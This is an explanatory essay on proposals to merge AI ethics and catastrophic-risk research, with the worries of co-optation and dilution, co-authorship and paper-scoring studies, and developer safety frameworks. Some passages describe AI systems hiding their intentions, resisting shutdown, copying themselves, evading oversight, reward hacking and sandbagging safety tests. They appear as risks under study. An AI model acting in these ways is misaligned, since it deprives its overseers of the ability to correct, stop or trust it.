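# Co-optation and dilution: two worries about joining AI ethics with catastrophic-risk research

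## Two research communities and the case for joining them

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence has two main branches. AI ethics researchers study harms to people and groups, mostly from systems in use. Their topics include bias, injustice, labour, surveillance and accountability. Catastrophic-risk researchers try to prevent very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. People often call this work "AI safety", but others use that name for a much wider range of research.

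Since 2023 several researchers have proposed joining the branches through a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and institutions around it as one system. Some ethics scholars fear co-optation, in which AI developers would adopt the language, gain legitimacy from it and keep their old priorities. Some catastrophic-risk researchers fear dilution, meaning that their concern would lose meaning, attention or resources under a broader heading.

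### Two branches and their habits

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology get made). Researchers in the field ask whether a model treats groups fairly, who is responsible for the harm an automated decision causes, and whether the people affected can find out how it was made. They tend to look for the causes of failures in institutions that carry old inequities into new software, and much of their evidence comes from deployed systems. Their specialist venues include the conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

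Roytburg and Miller trace catastrophic-risk research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into an engineering agenda that included reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work humans cannot easily check. Researchers in this tradition tend to blame failure on a badly specified objective.

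Catastrophic-risk research centres on loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the argument for taking it seriously. Engineers can, in the not-too-distant future, build machines vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking power. Unless someone makes sure that such a machine's goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Almost any goal then gives the machine a reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and hide its intentions while it is still weak. Häggström, a mathematician who says he sympathises mostly with catastrophic-risk research, concedes that nobody has literally proved the claim about goals.

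This kind of argument is central to the dispute over evidence. Catastrophic-risk researchers test models in the laboratory, but they also rely on formal results, thought experiments and forecasts, because they want to prevent an event that must not happen even once. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that ethics researchers object to probabilities given without evidence, while catastrophic-risk researchers object that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. Much of the dispute over money and urgency comes from disagreement about how likely loss of control is.

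The two fields also differ in where their researchers work and publish. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding 2024), a report on a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, much catastrophic-risk research takes place at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the rest comes from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The effective altruist community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, funds these nonprofits. Researchers present their results at computer science conferences and on the Alignment Forum, a website that serves as a kind of substitute journal and whose moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute.

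AI ethics researchers work in universities, in independent institutes and inside the companies whose products they criticise. Bristow and colleagues report that these researchers complain of scarce funding and professional penalties for speaking up, often at companies that now invest in catastrophic-risk work or at least profess to care about it. That history explains some of their suspicion of invitations to work with catastrophic-risk researchers.

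Individual people don't fit neatly into the two camps. Bristow and colleagues call the camps stereotypes and find plenty of shared ground, including support for many of the same regulations and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", also fit poorly, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and a failure of control could do serious damage within a decade. Still, the stereotypes describe a real pattern, since Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within one field.

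### What "sociotechnical" means

Suppose two employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and it scores people with gaps in their careers slightly too low. At the first, a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking only to decide the order. The second automatically rejects everyone in the bottom half, so it turns away carers and people who have been ill without anyone looking at their files. Testing the model alone would reveal the error but not how each employer uses the ranking, which determines most of the harm.

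Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, trace the term "sociotechnical" to Britain after the Second World War, when a mine owner brought in large new machines that should have raised output per worker. Discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had built their working lives around small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines broke up the teams and made each person's contribution anonymous. The researchers concluded that to restore efficiency, the owner had to treat the machinery and the social order of the mine as a single unit.

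The analysis may have helped the miners, but an owner who wanted more coal had asked for it, and nothing in the concept determines whose purposes it should serve. Chen and Metcalf also insist that sociotechnical analysis complements technical analysis rather than replacing it. They complain that policymakers and companies often use the word "sociotechnical" so loosely that it loses its specific value.

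### The proposal

The best-known call for a shared approach is *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They begin with how the rapid spread of large language models had led companies and governments to turn to AI safety for answers. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in the field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce. Research priorities were therefore forming around a technical agenda. According to the summary of the editorial in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), that agenda cannot settle what accountability companies owe or how society should govern a potentially transformative technology. Lazar and Nelson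 conclude that only a sociotechnical approach can limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI.

The conclusion excludes less than it seems to. If a sociotechnical approach includes the technical work, few catastrophic-risk researchers have reason to deny that such an approach is necessary. But agreeing on the word "sociotechnical" does not settle the hard question of how to divide staff, money and attention within that approach.

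One argument made at the Stanford workshop uses a mathematical result from catastrophic-risk research. Suppose a person's welfare depends on independent features x₁ to xₙ, but a machine maximises a proxy that includes only x₁ to xₖ, with k smaller than n. Valenzuela and Harding describe a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showing that, under mild assumptions, the machine eventually makes things arbitrarily bad for the person, because it sacrifices the omitted features to gain more of the included ones. If each feature instead represents what a different person cares about, the theorem implies that people whom the designers leave out end up worse off than before, which is close to what ethics researchers have long claimed. Some in the audience doubted that the result applies to real systems, where the features often depend on one another.

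Support has also come from inside the catastrophic-risk community. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger presents incentives as the central problem. Keeping a human in the loop is slow and expensive, and a developer that skips it keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk of extinction. Half-reliable systems make this worse because they are useful enough to sell before anyone can trust them. Krueger tells his colleagues that the ethics community has relevant expertise in governance, which, as far as he can tell, nobody in his own community understands very well. He later co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges past conflict between the groups and proposes work on the areas where they overlap.

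A more practical version of the proposal comes from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, borrow from safety engineering, which learned that engineers cannot certify a complex system by testing each part separately and adding up the results. Context decides whether a capability does harm, so evaluators must study context too. They propose three layers of evaluation, which teams can carry out in parallel:

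- **Capability:** what the system and its components do in isolation. For misinformation, an evaluator would measure how often a model produces false statements.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system. Here the evaluator would ask who reads the false statements, whether they believe them, and whether the product labels synthetic content.
- **Systemic impact:** effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. These might include a decline of trust in the media, which depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts.

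The team surveyed the evaluations it knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities and few covered the other two layers. It also claimed that its approach can coordinate the two communities' work because it covers risks that trouble both. That seems right in principle, since loss of control has a capability layer (can the model deceive its testers?), an interaction layer (would an operator notice and step in?) and a systemic layer, which includes Krueger's incentives. But the team's own list of harms barely covers loss of control. One broad category mentions systems that get around meaningful human control, but its detailed entries cover misuse of someone's likeness, manipulation, overreliance and exploitation of people's work, with no separate entry for systems that resist correction by their operators.

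Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying the term "AI safety" to existential risk may exclude researchers with other approaches to safety, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the catastrophic forecasts resist safety measures in general. They then try to show that the field is broader than existential risk. They selected 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained work on machines that resist correction and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, though research on goals that diverge from human preferences fell into a larger group. Since most of this work resembles safety practice in aviation or medicine, they conclude that the field should adopt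 an inclusive and pluralistic idea of AI safety.

The review shows that a large technical literature on safety has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the community that worries about loss of control, because its search terms matched almost any paper on "robust" machine learning, though the reviewers then screened out papers with no stated safety motive. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their method also left out most preprints and all of the Alignment Forum, where much catastrophic-risk work appears. They add that they do not want to diminish work on existential risk, and they expect a broader field to attract more funding, a prediction that a count of papers cannot test.

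### The two worries

The co-optation worry applies even to an honest company. Developers hold the models and the usage data, and they decide when to release a product. Suppose one of them hires ethics researchers, publishes evaluations at all three layers and calls its work sociotechnical. Outside critics find their own vocabulary in the company's reports, and regulators see a firm that appears to have its risks under control. If no finding can delay a launch, the company has improved its standing without changing its priorities. Weidinger and colleagues saw part of this danger, since they write that evaluations must have real consequences. An audience at Stanford raised a similar doubt about a Google DeepMind project that held focus groups with marginalised communities to draw up rules for language models. According to Valenzuela and Harding, audience members asked how much legitimacy such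 an exercise could confer when a leading developer ran it and researchers, not community members, wrote the rules.

Dilution could also happen without anyone intending it. A safety institute with a broad mandate must choose what to measure, and harms that are already happening come with data, victims and political support. The most convincing evidence of an irreversible loss of control would come too late to use. Staff and money would then drift towards problems that yield results, and the institute could truthfully report that it covers every kind of AI risk while hardly anyone there studies whether humans could stop a dangerous system. The concern was not well established to begin with. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observed that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and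 that researchers were more likely to explain relevant work through smaller-scale problems. ARCHES welcomed that overlap as a basis for collaboration. A pessimist would reply that an institution can easily drop a concern it only ever describes as something else, and that this mistake could not be corrected afterwards.

The two worries are compatible, because a developer could use the same broad language to resist both groups. When ethics researchers ask it to withdraw a hiring product, it can point to its work on extreme risks. When catastrophic-risk researchers ask it to promise to halt training if a model evades oversight, it can answer that responsible safety means balancing many kinds of harm. Neither group gets a binding commitment. A company that cuts its work on loss of control has therefore not necessarily done more for ethics research, and it may be neglecting both even if it often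 uses the vocabulary of ethics.

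## How far the two fields have joined in practice

Both worries are about the two fields merging, so it matters how far they have merged. Researchers have measured this by mapping co-authorship and by scoring how papers in one field treat the other. They found that the fields are largely separate, although several of the main figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the other three were FAccT, AIES and a smaller meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". On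 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the search had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of each match and discard papers whose main topic was neither field. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. The filtering left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

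Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, papers that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the remaining 609, or 9.5%, counted as mixed. This is a crude measure of integration, and the true share of joint work could be higher or lower. The safety list includes the words "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper can count as mixed because its abstract describes the validation of a new metric. A paper on a problem relevant to both fields can also count as pure because it uses the vocabulary of only one.

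The main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose, for example, that a network has eight researchers, four in each field, and ten co-author links, with four between ethics researchers, four between safety researchers and two across fields. Eight of the ten links stay inside a field, so homophily is 80%. Random pairing would give about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs come from the same field. Each field also looks more open than the network as a whole, because a cross-field link counts against both fields but only once in the overall total. Ethics researchers take part in six links, and four of those (67%) stay inside ethics.

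Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These percentages imply that random pairing would put only about half of the links within one field, so authors strongly prefer their own field.

It is less clear who belongs to either side. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51% are labeled "mixed", which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

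Part of the explanation is that an author counts as pure only if every keyword match in every paper falls on the same side, so authors who publish more are more likely to count as mixed. Someone with nine papers on reward hacking and a tenth that mentions copyright is mixed, for example. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom have a single paper, only 18.3% are mixed. So the 51% doesn't mean that half of the regular authors do both kinds of research.

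The three homophily percentages fit together exactly if every link involves only safety authors and ethics authors, which leaves no room for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either assigned each mixed author to the nearer side or left those authors' links out. If they assigned them, the 83.1% figure covers people who lean one way, many of whom have published something using the other field's vocabulary. If they left them out, it covers only specialists and misses the people most likely to connect the fields. Neither version proves that the two communities are completely separate, but both support the claim that researchers mostly write with people of a similar leaning.

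The claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people also needs care. Many researchers who have never worked together are connected by a chain of co-authors, in which A wrote with B and B wrote with C. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of them. (Their abstract says 5% of papers account for over 85%, but the detailed results concern authors.) But a few prolific people lie on most of the shortest chains in almost any co-authorship network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4%, so the split between the fields accounts for less than two percentage points. Their removal test, in which homophily rises from 83.1% to 90.7% without the 400 best-connected authors, is more convincing.

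They also found that chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected this way. By this measure, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher, and the ethics side looks more like scattered small groups than one cohesive group.

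Most of the "safety" papers in this collection also have little to do with catastrophe. The instructions to the language model used a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Some of the cross-field links must therefore be between fairness researchers and people who work on content filters. Links between ethics researchers and people who study loss of control are probably rarer than the overall figures suggest, though the collection excludes preprints and may miss some of these links.

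### How papers treat the other field

Researchers in the two fields can read and respond to each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this engagement in the text of about 3,550 papers, roughly half from each field. The ethics half is everything that AIES and FAccT published from 2018 to July 2025. For the safety half, they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 more from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research.

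A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the dispute between the fields. A passing citation earns a 2, and a paper needs to make the other side's arguments a major thread to earn a 3. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one frame. Using a fairness metric as a technical ingredient earns a 2, while a 3 requires an explicit argument that the concerns are connected. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

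| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 3,370 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A paper in the confrontation group rejects the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack. Coexistence means presenting both sets of concerns without discussing where they conflict. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, means stating the disagreements openly and looking for problems the two fields can work on together.

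Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of all papers, but this is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems because the model's instructions were strict. A safety paper that covers fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it also addresses ethics research as a field, which many papers have no reason to do. A paper on noisy training labels, for example, would gain little from discussing the politics of AI ethics. Without the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields, nobody can say whether 95.4% is unusually high. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share many subjects, including interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and methods for learning what people value, though researchers in each field seldom discuss the other's work on them.

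Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Among those that do, critical bridging is about equally common, at 4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety. Safety therefore has a larger overall share of bridging papers mostly because more safety papers mention ethics. Confrontation is much more common in ethics, where 5.5% of the papers that refer to safety reject its framing, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that refer to ethics. Safety researchers rarely reject the framing of ethics research in print, which could mean that they agree with it or that they don't think they need to answer it.

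### Does coexistence amount to co-optation?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that coexistence can allow "superficial co-optation", the first of the two worries, in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover and leave their own methods and priorities unchanged. Coexistence is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers, and they suggest this may be because safety researchers have taken up recent calls for a sociotechnical approach, such as Lazar and Nelson's, without deeply integrating the concerns of ethics research.

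That story is plausible but fits their own scale badly. A paper had to score high on integration to be in the coexistence group, so the model must have rated it as connecting the two fields' concerns. Such a paper lacks any serious discussion of what researchers in the other field think, which may be due to opportunism or to the page limit. The scores also don't measure whether anyone gained legitimacy from the paper or whether an employer changed its priorities, and co-optation depends on both. The 72 papers are a reasonable place to look for co-optation, but finding out whether it occurred would take further research.

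In a further analysis, a language model read the 163 papers outside the disengaged group and coded which risks and remedies were central to each. Labour exploitation came up in 16% of the confrontation papers, 2% of the bridging papers and none of the coexistence papers. Misleading claims about what AI can do, or how safe it is, came up in 31%, 10% and 6%. Bias and discrimination showed no such drop, at 28%, 27% and 35%. This is roughly what one would expect if more conciliatory papers left out the criticisms most awkward for developers. But the groups are small (16% of the confrontation papers is five papers), and with 94 codes, some will differ by chance. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grouped the codes into 15 themes, only the theme about openness and security differed significantly between modes. They did not check the coding against an independent human judgment.

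The same codes are relevant to dilution. Catastrophic and existential risk was central to 10% of the coexistence papers and 15% of the bridging papers, so joint work does cover these risks, though bias came up more often. These low shares are not a clear sign of dilution, because extreme risks are a minority interest in ordinary safety papers too. In the annotations of the full collection, resistance to shutdown appears 34 times and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors, appears 37 times, compared with 282 times for poor modelling choices.

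The titles and abstracts of the two fields have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Co-optation would produce this pattern of converging language with little engagement between the fields. The same pattern would appear if safety researchers had started studying chatbots with millions of users, because ethics researchers were already describing the everyday harms of these chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

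### How far to trust the scores

The language model's scores and the human annotators' scores differed considerably at first. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures show that they found the model's scores acceptable after reading its reasons, which is a weaker test than agreement between people who score independently.

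They also reviewed all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. The disengaged group is so large that if two in every hundred of its papers were really examples of critical bridging, the total for that mode would rise by about 67, from 59 to more than double that. Joint work would still be rare, but comparisons between modes could change.

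The choice of material probably matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata, and so missed the arguments on the Alignment Forum. They also excluded the framing "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found it unclear what the term means in practice and how it differs from other safety work. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes the literature where a merger would be easiest to find. It also weakens their suggestion that calls for a sociotechnical approach explain the coexistence papers. If two specialists in the relationship between the fields can't tell what the label covers, a developer could adopt it without committing to much.

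### What researchers say about working together

Paper counts do little to explain why joint work is rare. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) examines research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. It draws on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17 of them. The team recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two communities together. The study sorts respondents into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers, so it doesn't directly measure the split between safety and ethics.

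Most respondents did not see themselves as belonging to a single camp, and 77 of the 93 named more than one research area. Technical researchers nevertheless collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Compared with sociotechnical researchers, they also saw less advantage in studying people over using methods such as automated benchmarks. Yet respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on the severity of the risks they rated, from the erosion of human skills to human extinction. At least among people who attend this kind of conference, the divide seems to come more from differences in method than from disagreement about how bad the outcomes would be.

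Some of the obstacles are ordinary ones, such as expense and career pressure, and don't involve co-optation. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with human participants, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of human-AI interaction. The people who control careers also often don't want this work. A doctoral student with sociotechnical interests described fitting them into a thesis that would still look like standard AI research to a technically minded supervisor.

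Interviewees valued the conference as a joint venue, but some found the bridging superficial, and one said that it "didn't quite work this year". Another thought that the community still leaned towards safety because safety groups had more money and presence. Roytburg and Miller point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give parallel tracks that never meet as an example of compartmentalized coexistence.

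Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", which means including human participants superficially so that a study appears valid. For example, a team might add ten hurried user interviews to a benchmark paper and describe the result as human-centred. The team would gain the method's credibility without doing the work that justifies it, much as a company might by adopting the vocabulary of ethics. Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that existing human studies are too poorly designed to answer their research questions, but the paper presents human-washing as a danger to avoid and does not try to count cases.

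The sample probably overstates how friendly researchers in the two fields are to each other. It comes largely from a conference about joining the fields, and researchers with no interest in the other field had little reason to attend or to answer a survey afterwards. It also includes few industry researchers, and the people who volunteered for interviews were likely to favour research with human participants already.

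### What low integration means for the two worries

The two fields have barely begun to merge in the research literature, so the merger is unlikely to be why a company ignores its ethics team's findings today, or why work on loss of control is short of money. Both worries are mainly forecasts of what would happen if the proposal to join them succeeded.

The publication figures are mildly reassuring about dilution. Only about one safety paper in twenty combines the two fields' concerns, so the published papers offer little evidence that ethics is absorbing catastrophic-risk research. But dilution can happen without joint papers, for example if a government widens a safety institute's mandate or a funder broadens a grant programme while researchers keep publishing in the same venues. Evidence of that would appear in budgets, staffing and mandates well before it appeared in co-authorship. The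 effects of a low level of integration also don't show what a high level would do.

Low integration is less reassuring about co-optation, because a developer can take the vocabulary of ethics research from published papers without working with the people who wrote them. If few researchers know both fields well, few can tell whether a company has adopted a method or only its name. For example, a safety researcher who reviews a "participatory" evaluation may not think to ask whether the participants could change anything. Distance does give ethics researchers one kind of protection, because a company can't easily claim the endorsement of people who refuse to work with it. But it also makes them less likely to have a say when the company decides what "sociotechnical" will mean.

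## How developers could adopt sociotechnical language and keep their priorities

For a developer to co-opt the word "sociotechnical", five things would have to happen. First, the critical term gains standing among researchers and officials. Second, the developer starts to use it. Third, the term comes to mean, inside the company, whatever engineers can measure in a model. Fourth, regulators and the public trust the developer more because it uses the term. Fifth, the developer keeps making the same decisions as before.

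Some of these steps are better supported than others. Researchers have described how the meanings of such terms narrow, and companies publish enough about their release rules for outsiders to see which harms count in a release decision. There is much less evidence that a developer gains trust by changing its vocabulary, so that step is mostly an assumption.

### Co-optation, decoupling and ethics washing

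The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic definition of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as taking new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to the organisation. He was studying the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor part of the American South.

He distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders visible positions and a share of the responsibility but keeps the power. The Authority did this with local associations of farmers. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives up real power to a group strong enough to damage it, usually without saying so. The Authority left much of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. Under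 their influence, it retreated from its plans for public land around the reservoirs and worked against another federal agency that helped poorer farmers.

Ethics scholars who worry about co-optation mostly mean the formal kind. Selznick's other case shows that outsiders can also change an organisation if they have something it needs. Ethics researchers on a developer's advisory panel rarely have that leverage, although a regulator or a large customer might.

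Decoupling can happen even when an organisation has no critics to co-opt. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect, such as a planning department or a formal evaluation procedure, and then shield everyday work from those structures. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) added a variant in which staff carry out the policy faithfully but the policy has little to do with its stated goal. An AI company would fit this variant if it ran the same bias benchmark before every release even though the benchmark didn't resemble anything its customers do.

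Luciano Floridi (2019) described ethics washing as making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, treats the term as another name for decoupling, but ethics washing implies a motive to mislead, and a company can fall short of its principles simply because it is disorganised.

Two studies that Ruster cites suggest that such gaps are common. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) looked at the thousand firms on *Fortune*'s 1994 list. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which are cheap, but how far they put them into practice varied widely. Bughin (2024) found that few large global firms had extensively put responsible-AI principles into practice. Neither study is specifically about frontier AI developers. The wide variation in the older study also means that some firms did follow through, so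 outsiders can infer little from a firm's published principles about whether it acts on them.

### How the term narrows

"Sociotechnical" has spread far enough that researchers now study how people use it. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, searched three academic databases in October 2024 and retrieved 1,525 articles to screen. Their preliminary reading found three conflicting uses:

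- Instrumental authors use the word to make a technical product easier to sell, more legitimate or compliant with regulation. They may add a checklist of social considerations at the end of a project, for example.
- Implementation-oriented authors try to change how people build systems, through participatory design or audits in the setting where a system operates.
- Critical authors use the word to question who holds power over a system, whose knowledge counts, and whose labour and resources went into it.

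To fix the hiring model that scores people with career gaps too low, an instrumental team would adjust the scores. An implementation-oriented team would bring recruiters and rejected applicants into the redesign, while a critical scholar might ask whether employers should rank people this way at all. All three could call their work sociotechnical, so a regulator who read only that word would not know which kind of work they had done.

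Mehrotra and colleagues don't yet report how common each use is. They write that companies frequently use the language to signal ethical awareness without serious engagement, but their reference for this "ethical white washing" is a LinkedIn post by a member of the team. They also allow that some instrumental use comes from a sincere but limited understanding, so bad faith is hard to infer from the text alone.

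The narrowing can begin before a company gets involved. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine-learning papers regularly promise social benefits but support those promises only with measures of model performance. One example is face recognition, which researchers advertised as nearly as accurate as humans, or as convenient and unobtrusive. A face-recognition error later led to the false arrest of Robert Williams. Kou and colleagues write that authors tend to rely on benchmarks alone even in the tracks that large conferences reserve for applications. They argue from examples, so their paper can't show how often this happens.

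A plausible reason is that reviewers know how to judge a benchmark score, whereas checking a claim about how a tool affects carers looking for work would take months of fieldwork. So the team replaces "does this system treat applicants fairly?" with "are its error rates equal across groups in this dataset?" and presents the answer to the second question as an answer to the first.

Some narrowing is unavoidable, though. Critics who want a binding rule need someone to specify what would break it, and that usually means a measurement. A developer can hardly promise to delay a launch over "harm to social relations" without deciding what would count. Narrowing is suspicious when the developer doesn't attach a consequence even to the narrower version.

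### A test for telling co-optation from learning

A company that learns from its critics also adopts their language, often before it changes anything else. This reference's own four-part test is meant to distinguish companies that have learned from those that have only adopted the language. Did any of these change after the developer adopted the new language?

1. Methods: does the developer now collect evidence that it did not collect before, for instance from people whom its systems affect?
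2. Staff and budget: did it give the work people and money, and keep them there?
3. Authority over release: can the people who study a harm, or a rule about that harm, delay or stop a launch?
4. Decisions: did the developer do anything differently because of what it found?

If a company advertises its sociotechnical approach but the answer to all four questions is no, that is decoupling. If the company also gains legitimacy from the advertising, it is co-optation as well. New methods and staff alone are ambiguous evidence, because the research could shape later decisions or serve only as publicity. The question about decisions matters most, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to answer, because they seldom know what the company would otherwise have done.

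Suppose a developer hires six social scientists and publishes a study of bias with every new model. In the latest study, the model rates otherwise identical CVs lower when they mention a career break. The developer lists this as a known limitation and launches on the planned date. Its release policy gives three reasons to hold a model back, none of which applies here: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the ability to speed up AI research.

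This developer changed its methods and its staffing, but it gave the new team no authority over release, and the study had no effect on the launch. That looks like co-optation if the studies have improved the developer's reputation. The charge would be much weaker if the team had persuaded managers to bar customers from using the model to rank applicants, because a real decision would have changed even though the release policy stayed the same. Usage rules, product design and the choice of customers also matter to the people a system harms.

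### Which harms can stop a release

The safety frameworks that leading developers publish are the best public evidence about authority over model releases. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI commits to not deploying it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

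To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A risk is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is net new if nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.

Most of the harms that ethics researchers study can't meet these criteria, however strong the evidence for them. If a model wrongly screened out 500,000 job applicants in a year and each lost $2,000 in earnings, the total loss would be $1 billion, far below OpenAI's bar. The harm would not be net new either, because employers also rejected carers unfairly before 2021. And since it would be spread over thousands of employers, it would never become a single disaster. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose a high bar and says that other parts of its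 safety work cover lesser harms.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also has a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google leaves other harms to its wider "AI responsibility and safety practices". The two frameworks compare as follows.

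| Harm | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can stop a release | Can stop a release |
| Cyberattacks | Can stop a release | Can stop a release |
| Acceleration of AI research | Can stop a release or further development | Can stop a release or high-risk internal use |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, no threshold | Can stop a release |
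| Models that evade oversight | Under research; relevant once a model crosses another threshold | Can stop a release or high-risk internal use |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Can stop a release, but the level is exploratory |
| Bias, labour conditions, surveillance | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |

Requiring risks to be measurable excludes most of ethics research and also some of catastrophic-risk research's central concerns about loss of control. OpenAI has no specific threshold for a model that resists shutdown, copies itself and acquires resources, or for one that deliberately underperforms in safety tests. It calls these "Research Categories" and plans to study them until it can define and measure the threats better.

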